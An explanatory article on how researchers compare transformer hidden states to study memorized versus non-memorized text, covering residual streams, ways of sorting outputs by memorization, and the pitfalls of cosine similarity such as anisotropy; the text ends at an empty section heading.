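# Hidden Representations of Memorized and Non-Memorized Text in Language Models

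## What are hidden representations, and what would it mean to store a fact as a concept or as a string?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Along the way it produces many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers), called hidden representations or hidden states. Some of a model's output repeats things from its training data, such as a line of verse, a phone number, or the name of an actor's mother. Researchers compare the hidden states behind this output with those behind other output to learn how a model stores what it repeats. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

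A model that correctly names Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer might store the fact as a string, a particular sequence of words that it can continue once the prompt contains enough of it. Or it might store the fact as a concept, something closer to an idea of the woman herself that many different sentences can call up and many different tasks can use. Hidden states are the obvious place to look for the difference.

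### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides a transformer into an input stage, a stack of layers and an output stage. One example of a prompt for such a model is "Tom Cruise's mother is".

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split varies by model, but suppose it gives "Tom", "Cruise", "'s", "mother" and "is". Each token has a vector, called its embedding, that the model learned in training. The original transformer of 2017 used vectors of 512 numbers, and large models now go into the tens of thousands. Many models also add a vector for the token's position. At this stage nothing marks "Cruise" as an actor's surname, because its embedding is the same here as in an advertisement for a Baltic Cruise.

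The five vectors then pass through the layers, of which a small model has 12 and the largest version of GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information passes from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that run side by side. For the position *i* that it is updating, a head computes a query vector *q*, and for that position and every earlier one, *j*, it computes a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query with each key and takes a weighted sum of the values:

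$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

*d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of dimensions in each key vector, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add to 1. At the position of "is", one head might put most of its weight on "Cruise" and so bring information about the actor to the end of the prompt. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, is a small network that processes each position separately.

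Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, as the compact equation in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) makes plain:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* is the state from the layer below, plus the attention output *a*, plus the feed-forward output *f*. This leaves out a rescaling step that most models apply before the attention and feed-forward steps. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has its own stream, and attention heads carry information between streams.

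To predict the next word, the model uses only the final hidden state at the last position, "is". It multiplies this state by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has the fact, "Mary" should be among the most probable tokens. The simplest way to generate text is to take the most probable token, append it to the prompt and run the procedure again, this time to get "Lee".

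Two features of these models affect every comparison of hidden states. The first is that attention runs only backwards. The state at "Cruise" can draw on "Tom" but not on "mother", so it is identical, at every layer, in "Tom Cruise's mother is" and "Tom Cruise's first film was". It can differ in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", where two words come before the name. The second is that the stream is a running sum, so information in it persists unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Two states at the same token therefore start from the same embedding, whatever the surrounding text, and each may also hold a lot of information about other tokens.

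### The reading state and the predicting state

Where in all this is the hidden state "for" Mary Lee Pfeiffer? There are two candidates, and they are easy to confuse.

The predicting state for "Mary" is the hidden state at "is", because the model computes the probability of "Mary" from it. At that moment "Mary" is not yet in the text. The reading state for "Mary" is the hidden state at the position of "Mary" itself, which exists only once the token has joined the prompt. Each position plays both parts, for different tokens (a real tokenizer might split "Pfeiffer" further):

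| Position | Reading state for | Predicting state for |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | "Mary" |
| "Mary" | "Mary" | "Lee" |
| "Lee" | "Lee" | "Pfeiffer" |

The balance between the two parts shifts with depth. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token in the earliest layers and usually the next token in the highest layers, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token. This change doesn't happen at a fixed layer. Vectors taken from layer 3 and layer 30 at the same position may therefore represent rather different things.

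The distinction matters in practice because the same name can appear in a question or an answer. Li, Zhao and Wen (2024), in *ROME* (unrelated to the better-known model-editing method of the same name), use pairs of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". In the first, they call Tom Cruise the Context Child and Mary Lee Pfeiffer the Generated Parent, since the model produces her name. In the second, her name is in the prompt, so she is the Context Parent. They describe generation as computing a representation from the previous tokens and then using it to produce the next. On that description, the Generated Parent is a predicting state and the Context Parent a reading state, though Li and colleagues do not use those terms. If so, comparing the two means comparing a vector used to predict a name with a vector computed after reading it, which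 is different from comparing the same name in two prompts.

### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

Memorized output is output that a model reproduces because it met that text or fact in training. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "to get there fast, you can take this", which a model might complete with "road", "train" or "plane" using general knowledge of English. Even if the exact sentence occurs in the training data, a correct completion is weak evidence of memorization. General knowledge would also allow "water", "wine" or "juice" after "crying over spilt", but only a model that has seen the idiom would have reason to single out "milk".

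Most definitions of memorization concern text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives a general definition in which a model memorizes when it can reproduce specific training sequences given a suitable context. This covers recitation but leaves out much of what people want from a model. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) separates verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces a sequence of training tokens exactly, from factual memorization, where the content matches a training text but the wording does not. In the paper's example, someone asks why cats see so well in the dark. The model may have seen the answer only in an encyclopedia-style article, but it can answer correctly without reproducing any sentence from it.

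Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, argue that a model which has memorized a passage verbatim has also memorized the facts in it, "though in a low-level representation". This does not necessarily mean the model can use that representation to answer questions.

Facts are also harder to attribute to memory than passages are. A model is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel by luck, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct answer does not reveal whether the model remembered it, worked it out or made it up and happened to be right. For example, one of the parent-and-child questions that Li and colleagues use is "Who is Jennifer Lawrence's mother?" The answer is Karen Lawrence, and the surname is already in the question. Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son, Tom Cruise, have different surnames, so a question that names one of them does not contain part of the answer.

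### Two comparisons that answer different questions

One way to test whether hidden states differ during recall is to compare prompts of the same kind that vary in whether the model has memorized the completion. Haviv and colleagues separate idioms that a model completes correctly from those it gets wrong, add ordinary Wikipedia snippets as a further contrast, and track the prediction through the layers in each group. Li and colleagues make a similar split across idioms, Chinese poems, proper nouns, disease names and factual questions.

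Researchers can also keep the person or thing the same and vary the prompt, to find out whether the model uses the same representation for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in every prompt that mentions her. They usually compare representations using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Answering the first question does not settle the second. Suppose the hidden states behind memorized and non-memorized outputs fall into two clean groups. A model that worked like a lookup table, matching strings to their continuations, would produce this split because it would process prompts with an entry in the table differently from prompts without one. A model with a rich stock of concepts would produce it too. The split would therefore be evidence that the model retrieved something, but not of the form in which it was stored. It might not even be evidence of retrieval,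 since the people whose parents a model can name are presumably more famous than the rest, and fame alone could separate the groups.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Any two reading states for "Pfeiffer" begin with the same embedding, so they could resemble each other even in a model that has no information about her. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that interpretability researchers need to consider carefully what they may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

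### What the string view and the concept view predict

On the string view, a model stores a fact as a particular sequence of tokens, which it can use only when much of the sequence is present. Idioms are the natural example. Haviv and colleagues chose idioms whose endings can be predicted only from the whole prompt. For example, "over spilt" on its own has little to do with milk. On the concept view, the model stores a representation of the thing or fact that different wordings call up and different tasks can use.

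The views lead to different predictions when the prompt differs from the training text. Suppose a model has learned the fact only from the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

| Test | Example prompt | String view | Concept view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise is" | Failure, since too little of the string is present | Success, since both wordings call up the same fact |
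| Translation | "La mère de Tom Cruise est" | Failure, since the string is in English | Success, if the model handles French |
| Reversed question | "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" | Failure, since the string runs the other way | Success, if the link works from both ends |
| Multi-step question | "What did Tom Cruise's mother do for a living?" | Failure, since no single string joins the two facts | Success, if one fact can feed the next inside the model |

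For the multi-step question, the model must also have learned her occupation from some other text.

Real tests are less clear-cut than the table, partly because famous facts appear in training data in hundreds of wordings and several languages. A model that stores only strings might therefore have a suitable one for every paraphrase a researcher tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues deal with this by writing documents about invented events, whose facts should appear nowhere else in the training data, and then asking questions about them.

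A model can also pass a paraphrase test without having much of a concept. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) considers a model that has learned to complete "Barack Obama was born in" and is then asked "Where is Barack Obama from?". The possible outcomes it lists range from rote memorization to forming abstractions for entities and predicates, with "generic association" in between, and it introduces control facts to distinguish association from real memory of the fact. In the Cruise example, a model that merely linked the two names would pass the paraphrase test, but it would also complete "Tom Cruise's sister is" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A translation test has the same weakness for celebrities, because their names look alike in English and French. A fact about Germany is a harder test, because the country's French name is "Allemagne".

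Reversed questions are not quite a decisive test of whether a model stores a fact as a concept. Hartmann and colleagues note that "[PERSON 1] is the parent of [PERSON 2]" contains the same information as the corresponding sentence about the child, but a model with concepts may not be able to use that information starting from either person. Similarly, a telephone directory has an entry for each subscriber but is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. A model could have a well-formed representation of Tom Cruise, available in any wording or language, with his mother attached to it and nothing about him attached to her. Failure on the reversed question therefore counts against a concept of the relation that works in both directions, but the model may still have a concept of the person.

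Both success and failure on multi-step questions can be ambiguous. Hartmann and colleagues describe a model whose training data states that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, but never where A studies. If the model can write out intermediate steps, strings could be enough to answer, because it can write B's name and then use that name as the opening of the second string. The test is informative about concepts only when the model has to answer immediately. Even then, a model that stores both facts as concepts may fail. Computation at a given position runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model must retrieve B early enough for a higher layer to add the university. If the layers that can retrieve the second fact come before B is available, the model can't use that fact to answer.

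Mixtures of the two are possible and probably to be expected. Kirchenbauer and colleagues stress that verbatim and factual memorization can occur together, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) treats even word-for-word recall as entangled with a model's general language ability. Exact copying may itself be more than one phenomenon. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides it into three types. A single model could store a prayer as a string and Tom Cruise as a concept. It could also store one fact both ways, using the string when the prompt matches the training text and the concept when it doesn't. Or it could have a concept that works across different wordings but not across languages.

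## How are outputs sorted into memorized and non-memorized groups?

To sort outputs into memorized and non-memorized groups, researchers can check whether a model reproduces its training data, if that data is public. If it isn't, they look for prompts that the model could hardly complete correctly without having been trained on the text. Some researchers instead add their own text to the training data, so that they know the model was trained on it. The resulting groups often differ in much more than whether the text was memorized.

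### Checking against the training data

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, study 20 models from six families whose training data is available, including Pythia, OLMo and the code model StarCoder. They give a model 32 tokens from its training data and let it generate the next 32 by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. The memorization score is the share of generated tokens that match the training text:

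$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(x_k = y_k)$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th token the model generates, *y<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th token of the real continuation, and *n* is 32. The term inside the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. A sequence with a score of 1 is fully memorized, and one with a score of 0 is unmemorized.

Suppose, for example, that each word is one token, *n* is 8, and the prompt is "It was the best of times," from *A Tale of Two Cities*. The real continuation is "it was the worst of times, it was". A model that generates "it was the worst of days, it was" gets seven of the eight tokens right and scores 0.875. A model that generates "and it was the worst of times, it" scores 0, because the formula compares the texts position by position and the extra "and" moves seven correctly ordered words one place along. An unmemorized group could therefore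 contain some text that the model has clearly memorized.

Scores in all 20 models cluster near 0, with a sharp spike at 1. Comparing only the two ends leaves out the sequences in between, which makes the contrast cleaner but also more extreme.

Whether a sequence counts as memorized also depends on the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues looked for the fewest prompt tokens that still produce a memorized continuation, and for Pythia and StarCoder this was often half the original prompt or less. They also review earlier work on GPT-Neo models, in which the number of memorized sequences varied with prompt length. In studies of this kind, a "non-memorized" sequence is one that the model did not reproduce from the specific 32-token prompt it was given.

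### Prompts that are hard to complete without memory

Most developers do not publish their training data, and searching trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation even when they do. Haviv and colleagues therefore looked for sequences that would indicate recall in any model that completed them. They required the last word to be the only correct continuation wherever the prompt appears, and to depend on the whole prompt, as "milk" does in "crying over spilt milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second requirement because a model could predict "dogs" from "cats" alone.

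They collected English idioms from four sources and filtered them in three steps. First, they removed idioms of fewer than four words, because a prompt like "break a" has many reasonable endings besides "leg". Next, they gave fragments of each prompt to four language models and removed the idiom if at least three could predict the last word from a fragment, as with "go back to the drawing board". Finally, they removed idioms whose last word was too close in meaning to another word in the prompt. This left 814 idioms, including "make a mountain out of a molehill".

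Haviv and colleagues then sorted the idioms separately for each model, based on whether it completed them correctly. GPT-2 medium completed 364, which became its memorized group, and failed on the other 450. BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks, completed only 230. As a further contrast, the researchers used Wikipedia snippets with the same distribution of lengths as the idioms, and assumed that most of the snippets were not memorized.

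The criteria give good reason to trust the memorized group, but the non-memorized group may include text that the model has partly memorized. A model that completes "make a mountain out of a" with "mole" and then goes wrong, or that ranks the right word second, may still have stored much of the idiom. Haviv and colleagues offer their criteria only as sufficient conditions for detecting recall, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the text.

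Li and colleagues apply a simpler rule to a wider range of material, counting correct answers as memorized and incorrect ones as non-memorized. They use about 850 idioms, roughly 1,500 samples of Tang dynasty poetry, 300 proper nouns, 200 disease names and three sets of factual questions. They justify the idioms and poems by what they call "block in block out", meaning that the model takes in the whole phrase during training and has to reproduce it whole.

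That reasoning is weaker for some of their other data. For proper nouns and disease names, they say the target is the second-to-last word. In "Royal College of Art", one of their examples, this would be "of", which a model could predict from ordinary English. One of the factual sets asks about people's occupations and birthplaces, which a model will sometimes guess correctly. Another set asks questions whose answers are places, but its creators had already removed the examples that were easy to guess.

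### The celebrity question pairs

The third factual set contains 1,513 child-and-parent pairs built from a list of popular celebrities. Each pair has a question about a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, and the reverse question about the parent's child. If a model answers the first correctly and the second wrongly, the first becomes a memorized sample and the second a non-memorized sample about the same two people.

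Such pairs are common. LLaMA-3 8B answered 554 of the parent questions correctly, but only 106 of the child questions when asked them without any preceding text. So at least 448 pairs have a correct answer in one direction and a wrong one in the other. GPT-3.5 similarly answered 755 parent questions correctly, but only 248 child questions.

Li and colleagues chose this dataset to control for frequency, since both questions involve the same names. This is an advantage over comparing questions about Tom Cruise with questions about an obscure actor, but the two samples still differ in other ways. In the first question, the model sees the famous name and has to produce the unfamiliar one, while the second reverses this. The wording also differs, and so does the number of correct answers, because a person has one mother but may have several children. If the data lists only the celebrity, a model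 that correctly names the celebrity's sibling is marked wrong.

Li and colleagues also use the pairs to argue that factual questions test memory more than reasoning. When they asked about the parents first and kept that exchange in the prompt, LLaMA-3's accuracy on the child questions rose from 7% to 29%. They argue that a model that could reason from what it knew would not need the extra context. The result suggests that the model rarely works out the child from its knowledge of the parent, but it doesn't show that the model recalled each correct answer.

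### What else differs between the groups

A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could separate the groups using any difference between them, even one unrelated to memorization.

Under the correct-answer rule, every memorized output is right and every non-memorized output is wrong. Models are usually more confident when they are right, so differences between the two groups' hidden states might reflect confidence rather than recall. A better comparison would include outputs that are correct without recall, such as a sensible ending to an ordinary sentence. The Wikipedia snippets are closer to this than failed idioms are, but Haviv and colleagues did not require the model to complete them correctly.

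Frequency is another problem, for ordinary words as well as famous names. Chen and colleagues found that unmemorized sequences tend to contain rarer tokens, although token frequencies in the two groups overlap. Their figures are approximate because the search tool they used splits text into tokens differently from most of the models. Still, the overlap means researchers could select groups with matching frequencies.

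Matching for predictability is harder. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* found that predictable continuations were strongly associated with memorization in every type of text it examined. But memorizing a continuation also lowers its perplexity, so matching the groups on the model's own perplexity would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to study. A different model that was not trained on the text would give a fairer estimate. For prompts, however, the same study found that high perplexity was associated with memorization, except in text that follows a template. Its explanation is that an unusual prompt often identifies a single continuation in the training data.

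Li and colleagues report that their models did better with longer prompts and worse with longer missing words. When an answer has several tokens, they average the hidden states over those tokens, with a limit of four for most datasets. If the correct answer is one token long and the wrong answer reaches the limit, the averages would differ for reasons that have little to do with memorization. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation for every sequence.

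Then there is the type of text. Code repeats itself and follows strict rules, so a model can often reproduce it exactly. Chen and colleagues divide memorized sequences into structural text, such as code and mathematics, semi-structural text, such as legal documents, and free text, which is ordinary prose. These are the shares for some of their models:

| Model | Structural | Semi-structural | Free text |
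|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 75.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 74.3% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65.9% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.7% | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| OLMo2 7B | 44.7% | 9.7% | 45.6% |
| OLMo2 32B | 39.8% | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| OLMo3 32B | 44.4% | 7.9% | 47.7% |

A probe trained on Pythia's memorized sequences and a random sample of everything else could do very well by detecting code. The problem looks smaller in the OLMo2 and OLMo3 models, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers collected the data. They took the same number of sequences from each source, and for OLMo3 they had 24 sources of free text and 15 of structural text. Structural text still had about one and a half times as many memorized sequences per source as free text in the 32B model.

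The exact percentages should also be treated with some caution. Chen and colleagues classify whole sources as structural or free text, so for Pythia the Enron emails count as structural and a set of mathematics problems counts as free text. In their more detailed counts for Pythia 12B, GitHub alone accounts for 78.7% of memorized sequences, more than the 74.3% the table gives for all structural text. The broad finding that code dominates Pythia's memorized text holds with either set of figures. Free text also tends to make up a larger share of what larger models in a family memorize, so comparing probes across model sizes may also pick up a change in the type of text.

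### Is exact reproduction always memory?

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* starts from the complete list of sequences for which Pythia models, given the first 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. It classes a sequence as recitation if it appears at least six times in the training data, as Bible verses and software licences do. It classes a rarer sequence as reconstruction if it repeats a short pattern or counts upwards, since the model might be able to produce it without ever having seen it. Everything else is recollection, where the model apparently memorized a text after only a few exposures.

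The study set the threshold at six copies because the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized text differ most at that point. The difference is clear among rare sequences and almost disappears for very common ones. Recollection is a small category, but it grows fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the smallest Pythia model to 11.3% in the 12B model. To test the taxonomy, the study trained statistical models to predict which sequences would be memorized. Separate models for the three categories did better overall than a single model for all the text, though they produced many false positives for recollection.

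In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier asked whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the model. They ran 64-token sequences through three sizes of Pythia and recorded the weights that the attention heads put on each position. The weights for a layer form a 64-by-64 grid. The researchers then trained convolutional neural networks, which are widely used on images, to identify a sequence's category from its grids. If two categories involve different patterns of attention, the networks should learn to tell them apart.

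Dentan and colleagues scored each taxonomy by its worst category, using F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The older taxonomy scored 64.7%, its F1 for recollection. About a third of recollection samples ended up in other categories, most often reconstruction. One example is a list of nearly identical file paths from the Kubernetes project. It has only five copies in the training data and does not fit the earlier study's strict definition of a template, but a reader could guess most of the next line from the previous one.

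Of the 54 taxonomies that Dentan and colleagues tried, the best had three categories and scored 89.0%. Non-memorized text is defined as before. Guessed text follows a template or has a continuation that overlaps heavily with its prompt. Recalled text is any other text that the model reproduces exactly, however often it occurs in the training data.

Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the new taxonomy still scores much higher when this is adjusted for. Most of the improvement comes from no longer separating common sequences from rare ones. The broader definition of guessing adds little, since three categories with the original template rule already score 87.7%.

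The result for guessed text has a simpler possible explanation. Diagonal lines appear in the attention grid when a continuation repeats its prompt, so the networks could be detecting repetition, which is what defines most guessed samples. The study also covers only attention and only Pythia. Its evidence that recollection has no attention pattern of its own is fairly good, but its suggestion that memorization after a few exposures may be illusory needs more support, since a model could process rare and common memories in the same way. For that suggestion, Dentan and colleagues rely partly on *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, which they cite as showing that most apparent cases of such memorization involve near-copies or templates that the exact-match rules had missed.

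A group of exactly reproduced sequences will include some that the model guessed rather than memorized. Researchers can easily remove these before comparing hidden states, because the rules for identifying them use only the text.

### Putting known text into training

Researchers who choose the training text themselves know what it contains and how often each item appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues do this for facts by using invented events. For exact strings, a common choice is a canary, a random sequence that the model could not produce by chance. A second random string in the same format, kept out of training, can serve as a decoy. The two match in length, frequency and style, so a difference in how the model processes them is good evidence of memorization. However, canaries are unlike most text that people care about, and a model may store a random string differently from a poem.

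For natural prose, a researcher can pair a passage from the training data with a paraphrase in the same style. The two have the same subject and similar sentences, but only the original's wording was in the training data. This prevents a probe from succeeding just because one group is legal boilerplate and the other is news. The control is imperfect because a famous line may be more fluent than any paraphrase of it, and paraphrases written by a language model may have stylistic patterns that a probe can detect.

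Even with planted text, researchers have to choose how to measure memorization. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on canaries, which are secret codes of 16 random characters. After 40 passes through the data, the model could reproduce all 20 of its text canaries. They then trained it further on material without the canaries and checked whether its memorization had changed.

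They used three measures. One was the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the target text, where a higher loss means that the model gives the correct tokens less probability. Another was the average loss over the 13 tokens of the secret code alone. The last was whether greedy decoding reproduced the canary exactly. Fan and colleagues give three cases in which the measures disagree:

| Canaries and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret code | Exact recall afterwards |
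|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then tasks on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Text canaries, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |
| Image canaries with little training, then tasks on screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% |

In the first case, recall has fallen but the 20-token measure shows no change, because the damage is at the last token of the code, outside the 20-token window. In the second, the measure has moved in the direction of weaker memory, but about 99% of the change is in the ordinary words before the code. The third case is ambiguous. The model has become better at predicting the first part of the code but worse at the code as a whole, and it recalls none of the canaries before or after. It may only have adapted to the format, and Fan and colleagues say they would need decoys to find out.

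These are small effects in one model. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds and picked the cases after seeing the results, so the table can't show how often such disagreements happen, only that they can happen even when the training data is known exactly. The method of generating text also affects the sorting. In the first case, greedy decoding failed in 7 of 60 attempts, all involving the same three canaries. When Fan and colleagues allowed 15 more samples per attempt, with tokens chosen partly at random, the model produced the full canary in 58 of the 60. A study that relied on greedy decoding would have put most of those failures in the non-memorized group.

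## What does the similarity of two hidden states measure?

Most comparisons of hidden states use cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the formula is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The main alternative is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between the two points, or ‖*u* − *v*‖.

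Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1 although they are about 20 units apart. Disregarding length is often reasonable for hidden states, because most models rescale a state before each attention and feed-forward step. Euclidean distance depends on length, but not on where the two vectors lie relative to the origin. Adding the same large vector to both leaves their distance unchanged but can raise their cosine similarity from 0 to almost 1.

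### Why unrelated states look alike

Suppose a model's hidden states have three dimensions, with a value of about 30 in the first dimension of every state and a mean of (30, 0, 0) over a large sample of text. The states (30, 1, 0) and (30, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 900/901, or 0.999, because they share the large first value. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Even (30, 1, 0) and (30, −1, 0) have a raw similarity of 0.998, although they become exact opposites after the subtraction.

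Real models have the same problem, which researchers call anisotropy. Hidden states share a few large directions, so even unrelated ones have high cosine similarity. The similarity is higher when the mean of the states is large compared with their differences from it. If each state is the mean plus an individual part *r* times as long as the mean, and these parts are perpendicular to the mean and to each other, any two states have a similarity of 1/(1 + *r*²). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives figures for the average state of each token type in GPT-2, where *r* is around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. For these values, the formula gives similarities of 0.61 and 0.92.

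Direct measurements are close to this. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. The study mainly compared the states of the same word, such as "dog", in different sentences, averaging the similarity across all the sentences containing it. If random words score 0.99, a score of 0.95 for "dog" would mean that its states are less alike than those of unrelated words, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-word average for each layer. After this adjustment, states for the same word were still more alike than states for different words, but the difference shrank in higher layers and almost disappeared in GPT-2's last layer.

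Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, attribute this to a few dimensions with large values, which hide the information that GPT-2's upper layers still carry about the word they are processing. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed to the average over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions supplied 97% of an average similarity of 0.885. In layer 11 of another model, XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99%. When they removed the five largest contributors and repeated Ethayarajh's test, states for the same word were consistently more alike than random pairs in every layer.

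Those numbers vary between hidden states, so they change how pairs rank as well as raising their scores. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarity scores explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. After they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5%. Euclidean distance was at least as sensitive to these dimensions, because it squares the difference in each dimension and so gives large differences even more weight. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without three of the dimensions explained 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

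The dimensions that dominate the score may also have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions had hardly any effect. Two states can therefore score as nearly identical because of values that the model barely uses.

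Some extreme values occur only at particular tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest value in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Only about four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence were extreme. They always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and stayed nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a group of tests from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages over other texts made no real difference, so the model needs these values even though they carry almost no information about the text. Any two starting tokens will have very similar states because of them.

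### Correcting for anisotropy

Timkey and van Schijndel tried four corrections and checked whether the corrected scores agreed better with people's ratings of how similar words are.

| Correction | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the mean state | Large gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardization | Subtract the mean, then divide each dimension by its standard deviation | The most consistent gains, except in BERT's early layers |
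| All-but-the-top | Subtract the mean, then remove the directions in which states vary most | Generally effective, but poor in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranking | Replace each value with its rank within the vector | Gains in every layer, often smaller than with standardization |

Centring fails when a dimension has a very large spread as well as a large mean. If the first dimension in the three-dimensional example ranged from −70 to 130, subtracting 30 would still leave values of up to 100 next to values of 1. Standardization fixes this, but it also gives every dimension equal weight, including any that the model hardly uses.

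A correction can also improve one comparison while making another worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests whether the distances between a model's states for 169 demographic groups match differences in survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs of groups from 0.185 to 0.301. But the relevant comparisons for the study were between groups of the same type, such as those defined by age and political party, and centring lowered the correlation within each of the three types tested. The result also depends on which mean is subtracted. If every prompt in a sample asks for a celebrity's parent, subtracting the sample mean removes whatever those prompts have in common, which might be part of what the researcher wants to study.

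Another approach is to leave the vectors alone and adjust the score. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale it using μ, the average similarity of unrelated questions in the same model and layer:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

After rescaling, unrelated questions average 0 and identical states score 1. A raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.88 if μ is 0.6, but only 0.17 if μ is 0.94. When μ is very close to 1, the division magnifies tiny differences, so Park and colleagues use raw scores when they plot individual layers. Rescaling also preserves the order of pairs within a layer, so it can't correct the ranking if a few dimensions determine which pairs score highest.

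### What else moves the score

Raw similarity scores from different layers are not comparable. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the average similarity between random tokens in GPT-2 is 0.46 in layer 8 and 0.89 in layer 12. The similarity of two states could therefore almost double between these layers without rising relative to the average.

Position has an even larger effect at the start of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in the first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. For tokens elsewhere, the averages were 0.62 and 0.56. A name that opens both prompts could therefore appear to have a stable representation because of its position. If two prompts are identical up to the end of the name, the similarity is always 1 in a causal model such as GPT-2, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

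Shared tokens raise the score because their states begin from the same embedding. They raise it further when researchers average the states over a prompt. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Jennifer Lawrence's mother?" might each have seven tokens, five of them shared. Suppose shared tokens have identical states, the states of different tokens are perpendicular, and every state has the same length. The averages for the two questions would then have a similarity of 5/7, or about 0.71, even though the states for the two celebrities don't resemble each other at all. Chat models add template tokens around each question, which increases the overlap. Park and colleagues leave these out and average only the question's tokens.

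Shared vocabulary also complicated their comparison of questions that mix two languages with versions written entirely in one. A mixed question with English grammar was closer to the English version, but it also contained more English words. Grammar still had an effect when they used only questions with a fairly even mix of words from the two languages. But when they kept the words and changed their order, the language of the words determined which version a question was closer to, and grammar affected only how much closer it was.

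### Averaging over a whole prompt

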